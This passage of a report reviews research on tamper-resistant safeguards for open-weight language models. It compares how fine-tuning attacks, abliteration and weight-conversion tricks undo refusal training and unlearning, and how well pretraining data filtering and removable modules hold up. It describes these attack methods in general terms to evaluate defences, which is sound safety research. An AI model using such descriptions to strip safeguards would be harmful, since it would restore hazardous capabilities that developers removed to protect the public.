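Resistance corresponds to the two requirements in this report, and trainability to a small adaptability gap *g_t*. Generalisation matters most under a whole-model requirement, because no developer can collect examples of every kind of harm. SpecDef resists tampering by slowing all fine-tuning, which sacrifices trainability, although Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions could target particular kinds of data.

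### What happened when other researchers tested the defences

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the biology version of TAR using the original team's model and code. They reran three of the original attacks, each consisting of 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology text, five times with different random seeds. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed and one had raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the reruns, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, compared with about 70% for the unprotected model.

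An attacker can make several attempts and keep the best one, so the average over attacks is a poor measure of security. An earlier version of the TAR paper averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that LoRA defeated the safeguard, but only two of the attacks used it, so averaging made those failures look minor.

Qi and colleagues also found why TAR stopped some attacks. The first few steps of fine-tuning produced very large gradients, which seemed to wreck the model before it could relearn anything. When training started more stably, the attack recovered most of the biology score every time. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their entropy loss partly to avoid a defence that worked only in the first few steps, but TAR evidently still had some of that weakness.

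The hardened model also recovered much of its score after fine-tuning on ordinary biology text from the set that TAR was supposed to preserve. That text should not have taught it the restricted material, so the knowledge had probably remained in the weights. RepNoise, another defence, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In the re-test, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid much of the protection.

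Hardening one safeguard can weaken another, which is a particular problem for a whole-model requirement. The TAR model became oversensitive to harmless biology questions, and it also answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused. A whole-model rule would require the developer to test for weakened safeguards elsewhere in the model, while a rule that covered only biology would not.

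Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used much smaller attacks, with at most 16 fine-tuning steps and 128 examples. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 70% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. Circuit breaking lowered the score to 26% with almost no loss of general ability, but the strongest tampering attack raised it back to 66%. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU did not help, as tampering raised the combination's score from 32% to 64%. A single training step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

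TAR was the exception, reaching only 36% after the strongest attack. But its score on a conversation test fell from 0.78 to 0.12 out of 1, and Che and colleagues found that its writing often lacked fluency. They also tested eight models trained for robust refusal, including versions with circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR, and found all of them vulnerable to tampering.

The attacker's settings can determine whether a safeguard appears to work. Rosati and colleagues compared how quickly various protected models relearned WMDP-Bio. At one learning rate, a TAR model took about 66 steps to reach 64%, and a circuit-breaking model took about 23 to reach 61%. At a rate ten times lower, the TAR model was still at only 31% after 510 steps, so someone who tested only at that rate would think TAR worked.

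Qi and colleagues compare this problem to certifying safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover other tools or longer attempts. A tamper-resistance rule would need to state *B* with similar care, including which kinds of modification it includes and how many times the tester may try.

### Tamper-resistant refusals in 2026

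*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, searching through 40 settings for each combination. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test. This condition matters because harsh training can produce a model that agrees to everything but knows very little. Without the condition, one model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

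All 21 models reached at least 0.74. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, including circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR. TAR lowered the worst result from 0.88 to about 0.76, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that drop, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones.

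Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Under full-strength attacks, the rebuilt TAR lowered the average harmfulness score on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. The results were better against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster reduced the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that fine-tunes a model on customer records without noticing a few bad examples. It would do little against someone who wanted to remove the refusals, since models still scored at least 0.82 for harmfulness after the strong attack with every defence tested this way.

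Defences also weaken as an attack continues. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences on four models and measured harmfulness as the same fine-tuning continued. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs with a defended model. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, every defended model's harmfulness ended within 0.013 of the undefended model's. SEAM and TAR failed against simple attacks in the tests mentioned earlier.

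*Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports a more hopeful result with a gate that blocks harmful training updates and lets safe ones through. The gate scores each training example and blocks the update if the score falls below a threshold. The developer sets this threshold once, strictly enough to block every example in a reference set of harmful data. In all six combinations of model and dataset, harmful fine-tuning did not change the rate of harmful answers from its level at release. But if the gate blocks all the harmful examples, the attack has nothing to train on, so the result mainly applies to data resembling the reference set. People who download a model also run its training software themselves, so they could remove a gate that works as a separate step.

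Fine-tuning is only one part of *A*(*B*). *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that a user running a model privately can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources, without changing any weights. Abliteration, a common form of tampering, finds and removes the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing. *INSEP* (November 2026) tries to prevent this by making the refusal direction inseparable from the rest of the model's activity. A whole-model rule would require one model to withstand all these kinds of tampering, but so far researchers have mostly built defences against one kind at a time.

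None of these results comes close to meeting a whole-model requirement with a substantial budget. Casper and colleagues note that papers introducing a defence often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples, but outside tests have not confirmed this. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

### Is the cost to adaptability unavoidable?

After release, the developer cannot see what data someone uses to train the model. Fine-tuning turns each batch of examples into changes to the weights. A safeguard inside the weights can respond only to those changes, so it must use them to distinguish the harmful training it should block from the training it should allow.

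Legitimate fine-tuning and tampering can look very similar. Suppose a company trains a model to answer every customer directly, without hedging or declining. Many of the weight changes that make it more compliant with customers would also make it more compliant with a fraudster. An idealised calculation shows how much of the training's benefit a defence could remove because of this overlap. Let *b* be the gradient for the company's task, *h* a direction in which refusals weaken, and *φ* the angle between them. If a defence could cancel the part of each update along *h*, a small training step would keep a fraction sin²*φ* of its benefit for the company. The company would keep all of the benefit at 90 degrees but only a quarter at 30 degrees. A whole-model safeguard must protect many such directions, and some of them, such as general willingness to comply, probably overlap with a lot of ordinary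 fine-tuning. A safeguard limited to virology would interfere much less with training a model to sort contracts.

This explains why a conflict is likely but doesn't prove that every defence must have one. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and can reach the same behaviour by different routes, and the overlap may be small for some tasks.

Rosati and colleagues proved a narrower limit, showing that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, including SpecDef. The attacker regains fast training by making the model larger, and the extra size grows only linearly. The theorem does not show how much adaptability a model must lose to reach a given level of resistance. It also does not rule out defences that work in other ways, which the team recommends looking for.

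The experimental evidence for the conflict is also somewhat indirect. TAR's losses on general knowledge and conversation are failures of stability, because they appear before any user has trained the model. The adaptability gap can be measured only after fine-tuning on an ordinary task. Tamirisa et al., Che et al. and Hossain et al. mostly report what the TAR-protected model can do as released, so their tests provide little evidence of how well a hospital or law firm could adapt it.

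Some evidence also suggests that a safeguard can sometimes survive ordinary training. "Self-Destructing Models" separated one allowed task from one forbidden task, but only in a small classifier. O'Brien and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning undid circuit breaking but left the biology scores of models trained on filtered data unchanged. Both cases involve a specific task or subject, so they support the domain-specific requirement more strongly than a requirement to protect every refusal.

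Casper and colleagues think that training after pretraining may never be able to deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. They also list approaches that researchers have barely tried, such as running tamper-resistance training for much longer, starting it during pretraining, or using a wider range of simulated attacks. Poor tuning may explain some of the general ability that models currently lose in tamper-resistance training. When Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for Booster and a version of TAR, the loss shrank in five of six cases. For Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell from 14 percentage points to 8, though the tuned model still failed to resist the full-strength attack.

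## Filtering one hazard domain out of the pretraining data

If only the biology safeguard has to survive tampering, a developer can keep hazardous biology out of the pretraining data instead of trying to remove the knowledge from a finished model. Pretraining data filtering removes documents or passages on a hazardous subject, called the forget domain, before training starts. The retain domain is everything the model should still learn. Several companies have mentioned such filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none had described its method or precisely measured the effect on its model. *Deep Ignorance* does both, using models small enough to train several times.

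### How *Deep Ignorance* selects documents

The training data included about 410 million web documents, far too many to screen with a large model, so the pipeline starts with a keyword search. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to extract specialist terms from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as containing biothreat-related knowledge. They then used the model to check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in their labelled biology papers were in the hazardous ones, which left 6,178 terms. A document containing fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training set. The search needs only ordinary processors, and about 92% of the web documents pass it.

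Documents with two or more of the terms go to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear on the web in a lecture or an exam, so the team also had a Llama model rewrite papers in those forms. The classifier scores each chunk of a document from 0 to 1, and the pipeline discards the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. The team deliberately set the cut-off low, preferring to remove too much rather than too little.

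Training had two phases, with 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of better material, including many academic papers. The team compared two main filters:

- The strong filter skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second.
- The weak filter does the same in the first phase but uses the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%.

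For the weak filter, the team replaced the discarded documents with others that contained listed terms but that the classifier had cleared, so that the model still saw about as much science. O'Brien has since said that extra general biology makes up for most of the damage to harmless knowledge. The filtered models were also trained on their remaining data slightly more than once, to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model.

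In a labelled test that included web pages, the keyword search caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier also discarded some seemingly harmless documents, including a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that Covid had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering.

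Filtering added little to the computation needed for training. Using the classifier in both phases would add 0.83%, and the weak filter added 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% came from generating synthetic examples for the classifier, and a developer could reuse those examples for the next model. The percentage should also fall as models grow, because filtering a given set of documents takes the same computation regardless of the size of the model trained on them.

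### What the filtered models lost and kept

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the data. This gave them an otherwise identical model, trained on unfiltered data, for every comparison. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the project's pretraining.

Some WMDP-Bio questions can be answered without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models could all answer 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone. The team removed those questions, leaving 868. They also ran a version in which the four options never appear together. It measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Guessing gives 25% in both versions.

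| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice without guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (continuing everyday scenes) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

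How much knowledge the model seems to have lost depends on the test format. On multiple choice, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance, and the weak filter cut that margin to 9. When each answer was scored separately, the filter cut the margin from 11 points to less than 2. Comparing the options sometimes lets a model rule out implausible ones without the relevant knowledge, so the separately scored results are probably a better measure of its knowledge.

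The weak filter barely lowered scores on the general tests, and the strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points. LAMBADA rose by seven points, but the model's reduced knowledge of virology is unlikely to be the cause. These scores can vary quite a lot for unrelated reasons.

The team tested knowledge of harmless biology with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, and found that filtering had only minor effects across their general tests. They left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. This is a sensible test of whether a model has kept its undergraduate biology, but it doesn't measure knowledge of the legitimate fields closest to the removed material.

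The unfiltered model also had less knowledge to remove than a stronger model would have. It scored 52.8% on the full WMDP-Bio test, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on much more data.

### Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous papers

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the papers from which the WMDP-Bio questions came, the best data available for the purpose. Each run made two passes through the papers, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA. The longest earlier attack they found on this kind of biology safeguard lasted 3,000 steps, with one example per step.

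Every model's WMDP-Bio score rose, but the filtered models finished noticeably below the unfiltered one. The model protected by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of the training.

The benign fine-tuning used the same settings, but with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in place of the papers. It undid circuit breaking but not filtering. This is to be expected if the filtered models never learned the hazardous knowledge, because ordinary training would then have no hidden knowledge to uncover.

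Circuit breaking held up better than filtering when the attacker put 16 solved questions in the prompt, and disturbing the filtered models' internal activations raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far. Using both defences together gave the best coverage. The team also tried to teach the model false biology by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts and mixing the results into the second phase of training. This didn't improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the model's test scores. The team suspects that even false text about biology helped the model get used to the subject and exploit patterns in the questions.

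O'Brien and colleagues call the result "tamper-resistance" instead of "tamper-robustness" because they don't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited supply of good data. Their attack takes little compute, so the protection depends mainly on how hard it is to collect the papers.

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues published a more serious challenge, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, which reports new attacks on the models that O'Brien's team had released. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs but respond to fine-tuning at different speeds. After a conversion to such an equivalent set, which took little compute, the filtered model learned the attacker's training questions about as well as the unfiltered model did in the same number of steps. Converting the unfiltered model instead made it slower to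 learn than the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the hazardous papers.

These attacks lasted fewer than 300 steps, and the converted filtered model still did somewhat worse on questions it had not trained on, so they don't overturn the 10,000-step comparison. But they suggest that part of the gap between the two models may come from how their weights happen to be arranged. A tester who wants to measure what a filter contributes should therefore try conversions of this kind first.

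### Anthropic's smaller reduction

Anthropic published its own experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. The team tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness and dropped everything above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, drawing the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples.

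At the chosen threshold, accuracy on hazardous questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores did not drop significantly on any test of harmless ability, including one on ordinary chemistry and biology. Scores on that test were the first to fall when the team filtered too aggressively.

*Deep Ignorance* removed half of the margin on one version of its test and most of it on the other. These results are only loosely comparable with Anthropic's, because the two teams used different questions and Anthropic did not report the size of its models or the share of data it removed. Some of the difference probably comes from how strictly each team filtered. O'Brien's team discarded more than 8% of documents and accepted many false alarms, whereas Chen's team chose a threshold that left harmless abilities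 intact.

The best classifier in Chen and colleagues' advance tests was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of what to flag. It was too expensive to run on everything, so the team used a much smaller fine-tuned model and, in one trial, had Claude review the documents it flagged. Surprisingly, the model trained on the data filtered in that trial did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. The reason may be that the team had tested the classifiers on synthetic documents that were too different from real web pages. A regulator would therefore learn more from testing the trained model than from checking its filter's accuracy on labelled examples. Casper and colleagues still list the curation of training data among the open technical problems for open-weight models.

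Chen's team left fine-tuning attacks to future work, so their experiment is evidence about selectivity and not about tamper resistance.

### Filtering single tokens

Both teams kept or discarded whole documents, but documents often mix subjects. A history of a war may spend one paragraph on a disease outbreak, and a medical article may be half about hospital budgets. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the forget domain and biology as the closest subject to keep. They counted virology and immunology as medicine, but not public health or epidemiology.

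In the paper's web data, 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. A document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half the tokens in those were not medical. Filtering out whole documents therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves small amounts of medical text in the documents it keeps.

To decide which tokens to remove, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signals. This let them mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running the autoencoder on all the data would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to predict the labels.

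They tried two ways of using the classifier. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder, so the model never reads the original token.

To measure the effect, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. If the filtered model used *C_f* and the unfiltered model would need only *C_b* to make the same average error, then:

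> slowdown = *C_f* / *C_b*

The slowdown grew with model size. For the largest model (1.8 billion parameters), it was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. It scored close to chance on two medical exams, and its answers to common health questions were mostly useless. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Scores on unrelated subjects held steady, while biology scores dropped slightly.

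The figure of 7,000 does not mean that an attacker has to do 7,000 times as much work. Rathi and Radford measured relearning separately, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tuning had also defeated in the earlier tests of TAR. At 1.8 billion parameters, relearning took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after token removal. Although filtering set larger models back more, relearning took a smaller share of their original training computation with every method, and the share fell fastest with RMU.

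### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the comparison with models of up to about 1 billion parameters and added another layer of protection. The method filters out medical documents, then once every 50 training steps changes the weights to make the model slightly worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table gives the results for the largest models. The first three columns show how much the loss on correct answers rose compared with an unfiltered model, so a higher number means more lost ability.

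| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | PubMed tokens needed to catch up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

Suppression made relearning take 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone, and it hurt biology performance much less than token filtering did. The advantage may not last, though. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning well past the catch-up point, the suppression and token-filtering models performed about equally on medical questions.

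Filtering also looks less selective in the table than in the accuracy scores. Under both document and token filtering, performance on biology fell about a third as much as performance on medicine, while other subjects were barely affected. The table measures loss, which is more sensitive than the number of right answers. Medicine also overlaps with biology more than bioweapons do, so a narrower filter could do less damage. Domains may be easier to separate in other kinds of data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models trained on protein sequences, filtering out viral proteins did not harm performance on other proteins.

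The catch-up figures are far smaller than the 305 million tokens that failed to close the gap in *Deep Ignorance*. The models behind them were also smaller, but the difference in what was measured probably matters more. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning how such papers are written, whereas answering the WMDP-Bio questions requires particular facts. A rule that specified only a number of tokens could therefore be very strict or very lenient, depending on which ability the attacker had to recover.

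### Is the rest of the model free to adapt?

Supporters of a domain-specific rule can argue that it prevents tampering in the dangerous domain and leaves people free to adapt everything else. So far, experiments have mostly shown that a filtered model keeps its general abilities as released, before any further training. The evidence for this is good, at least in small models and on standard tests, but it doesn't show how well the model will learn a new task when a company adapts it.

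The WikiText experiment doesn't settle this either, because the team reported the models' biology scores afterwards, not whether the filtered model had learned the new material as well as the unfiltered model.

An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* comes closer. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that the filtered model did badly only because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on the same 98,764 practice documents, after removing any that contained listed biology terms, and tested both again. This is also the procedure for measuring the adaptability gap *g_t*.

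| Test, after the same fine-tuning | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 43.6% | 41.6% | 2.0 |
| PIQA | 75.7% | 76.2% | −0.5 |
| LAMBADA | 61.6% | 61.7% | −0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0.0 |

The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models is close to zero on three of the four tests. On MMLU it grew from about 1 point before fine-tuning to 2 points after, and some of that may come from the biology and virology questions in the full test. The filtered model also remained about 10 points behind on WMDP-Bio, so the fine-tuning had not restored the hazardous knowledge. These results are encouraging, but practising exam questions is an unusual way to adapt a model, and it lowered both models' MMLU scores.

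Rathi and Radford provide some evidence from more typical training. They trained their largest models to chat using 460,000 example conversations, and the filtered models then handled everyday requests about as well as the unfiltered one. The loss was very slight, but they measured it in only one run.

They also trained the models to refuse medical questions while answering everything else. After this training, the model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A hospital supplier that wanted a chatbot to pass medical questions to a nurse could run into this problem with a document-filtered model, even though the supplier isn't trying to teach the model any medicine.

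None of these teams fine-tuned a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one on a realistic task, such as sorting contracts or answering customers' product questions. The claim that filtering doesn't affect performance on such tasks is therefore an inference from general test scores and a few experiments with small models, though there is no obvious reason to expect a large gap.

### Vaccine researchers and attackers

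A filtered model is most likely to lag behind an unfiltered twin when both are fine-tuned on vaccine research, diagnostics or antiviral drugs, but none of these teams ran that comparison. The *Deep Ignorance* keyword list gives some idea of what a vaccine researcher would be missing. A random sample of 100 terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and elvitegravir, an HIV drug. The weak filter also discarded a study of patients with hepatitis B and an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics.

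A researcher could try to fill the gap by fine-tuning the model on virology papers. If this fits within the budget *B*, it is one of the modifications in *A*(*B*) that the domain-specific requirement covers, regardless of who does the training or why. A virologist who restores the missing knowledge performs the same operation as an attacker, on much the same papers, so a model that resists everyone with budget *B* also resists virologists with that budget. The requirement therefore entails a large adaptability gap for any legitimate task that needs an ability above *τ_d*.

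In the medical experiments, Rathi and Radford's simulated attacker fine-tuned a model on PubMed papers, as a hospital might to build an assistant for its doctors. If the attacker needs 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, so does the hospital.

This doesn't rule out all work in virology. The requirement sets a limit at *τ_d*, so a model could in principle relearn a good deal of textbook virology and stay below it. Filters are much less exact and remove harmless and dangerous virology together. A large vaccine institute may have far more data than a lone attacker and could exceed *B*. A state weapons programme could do the same, and if the institute published its improved model, everyone else would get the restored knowledge without having to retrain the model themselves.

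O'Brien has suggested serving both groups by splitting the model in two partway through its development. The developer would do the main training on filtered data, then give one copy the usual chat and refusal training and release it to more than 99% of users. The developer would train the other copy further on the removed documents and other sensitive material, and offer it only to people who register in advance, such as biologists. He reasons that fairly few scientists may need the dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses), while much of the danger comes from the general public having it.

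Rathi and Radford suggest something similar for closed models and have some evidence that it would be practical. In their experiments, filtering had most of its effect early in training, and starting it 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective. They infer that a developer could filter from the start and add the removed material later at reasonable cost, without training a second model from scratch. They expect adding it back to remain quite expensive for an attacker, who would have to find the material first.

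O'Brien and colleagues mention a lighter alternative for companies that host their own models. The company would keep a single filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive documents only for trusted users. This works because a filtered model can still use information provided in its context, but that ability also limits how much protection filtering gives.

An open-weight developer could publish the general copy and keep the restricted copy on its own servers. Most people would lose little. The virologists would get a capable model, but they would have to send their unpublished research to the developer's servers and accept any later changes to the model. Avoiding those two things is a large part of why people use open weights. If the developer instead gave registered laboratories the restricted copy's weights, one leak would be enough to make the removed knowledge available again.

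## Training removable modules for several hazard domains

A developer that filters its training data has to choose which domains to exclude before training starts, and each choice needs its own training run. Covering every combination of biology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics would take eight runs, which is impractical for a frontier model. Another family of methods trains one model on all the data but steers what it learns about each hazardous domain into a separate set of weights. The developer can then delete any of those sets before release.

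### Gradient routing and unlabelled text

During training, the gradient gives the size and direction of each weight's adjustment. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. Parts of the network where the mask is 1 learn as usual, while parts where it is 0 learn nothing from that text. The whole network still helps predict the next token, so the mask controls only which parts learn.

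To remove a subject, the team added neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch. On tokens from that subject, they slowed or reversed learning in the original neurons of those layers so that the new neurons would learn the subject instead. They then deleted the new neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on harmless text to repair the damage.

Routing needs labelled data, just as filtering out the labelled documents does, but it can work better when some labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues tested a small model on children's stories, using those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland as the forget domain. When they labelled every such story, filtering was the hardest method to reverse by retraining. When they left some unlabelled, routing removed more than filtering did. An unlabelled story passes through a filter, and the model learns from it like any other text. With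 routing, the extra neurons already specialise in forests and help to predict the unlabelled story, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. The team calls this absorption. In another test, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's activations, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up there too.

Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, roughly in proportion to how much text the team routed. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, and deleting the neurons initially hurt performance more on ordinary web text than on virology. After the repair and some retraining on two hazardous documents, the prediction error was still 0.18 above its starting point on virology and 0.03 above on web text. The removal was selective, but the effect was small, and retraining on two documents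 is a very small attack.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method. They set aside a few neurons and attention heads in every layer as removable weights, and used a different rule for each kind of text:

| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled hazardous | All | Removable weights only |
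| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled harmless | All except the removable ones | All except the removable ones |

The last rule trains the model to manage without the removable weights. Deletion sets those weights to zero.

To measure how much unlabelled material leaks into the rest of the model, the team trained on stories in English and Spanish and then removed Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leak of 0.7%. With a filter the leak is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on any text the filter misses. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

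In a more realistic test, the researchers removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. This took 92 million biology tokens, the same as for a model trained on data strictly filtered to exclude biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It took 85 million tokens when the filter removed only biology articles, and 13 million when biology was removed with the unlearning method RMU.

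On general knowledge, the model trained with masking did only as well as an ordinary one trained with about 5% less computation. On the subjects closest to biology, the equivalent reduction was 38%, compared with 7% for the narrow filter and 67% for the strict one.

The version that keeps the removable weights is meant for trusted users. In the strictest setting, it was so poor at biology that an ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less computation. Looser masks cut that figure to 30% but made the deletion a little less thorough, so a developer has to compromise between a safe public version and a good restricted one.

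### How GRAM separates four domains

The research company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, extended the idea to several domains at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a large block of neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps that block as a core and adds a small module beside it for each domain, in their main experiment a tenth of its width:

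> *h_out* = core(*h_in*) + *m₁* × module₁(*h_in*) + … + *m₄* × module₄(*h_in*)

Here *h_in* and *h_out* are the activations going into and out of the block, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off or deleted.

On each batch of virology text, the core and the virology module predict together, and the module always learns from the result. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest case, in which the rest of the model learns nothing from such text. In the main experiment, it did learn from about half of those batches. More shared learning improves the whole model, including at the subject that removing the module is meant to erase. On general text, the core learns as usual, and one random module is switched on a fifth of the time so that the core works with or without a module.

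Roland and colleagues compare methods by asking how far into its training an ordinary model was when it first predicted a subject equally well. If the ordinary model reached that error after *s* of its *S* training steps, then:

> compute ratio = *s* / *S*

A ratio of 1 matches the ordinary model, and a ratio of 0.5 matches that model halfway through its training. The first test used a small model and children's stories, with four topics as the removable domains. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that pushes a finished model towards random guesses on the forget domain.

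| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics look high because a story about aliens uses mostly the same English as any other story. The relevant comparison is with a filtered model, which was never trained on the topic, and GRAM comes very close to it on every measure.

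The second test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers. The four removable domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language used as a proxy for specialised code. Each domain supplied about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. GRAM again roughly matched filtering on the removed domains, the kept domains and general text, and it produced five versions of the model from one training run, while filtering needed five runs. General performance stayed close to that of the ordinary model.

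For the relearning test, the team fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from a removed domain, about half a million tokens, and kept the best result from up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but the fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. This attack was weak compared with the main one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used nearly 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues expect a larger effort to recover part of the ability even from filtered models. Matching filtering also doesn't guarantee resistance, since modest fine-tuning on the removed viral sequences undid the filtering in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

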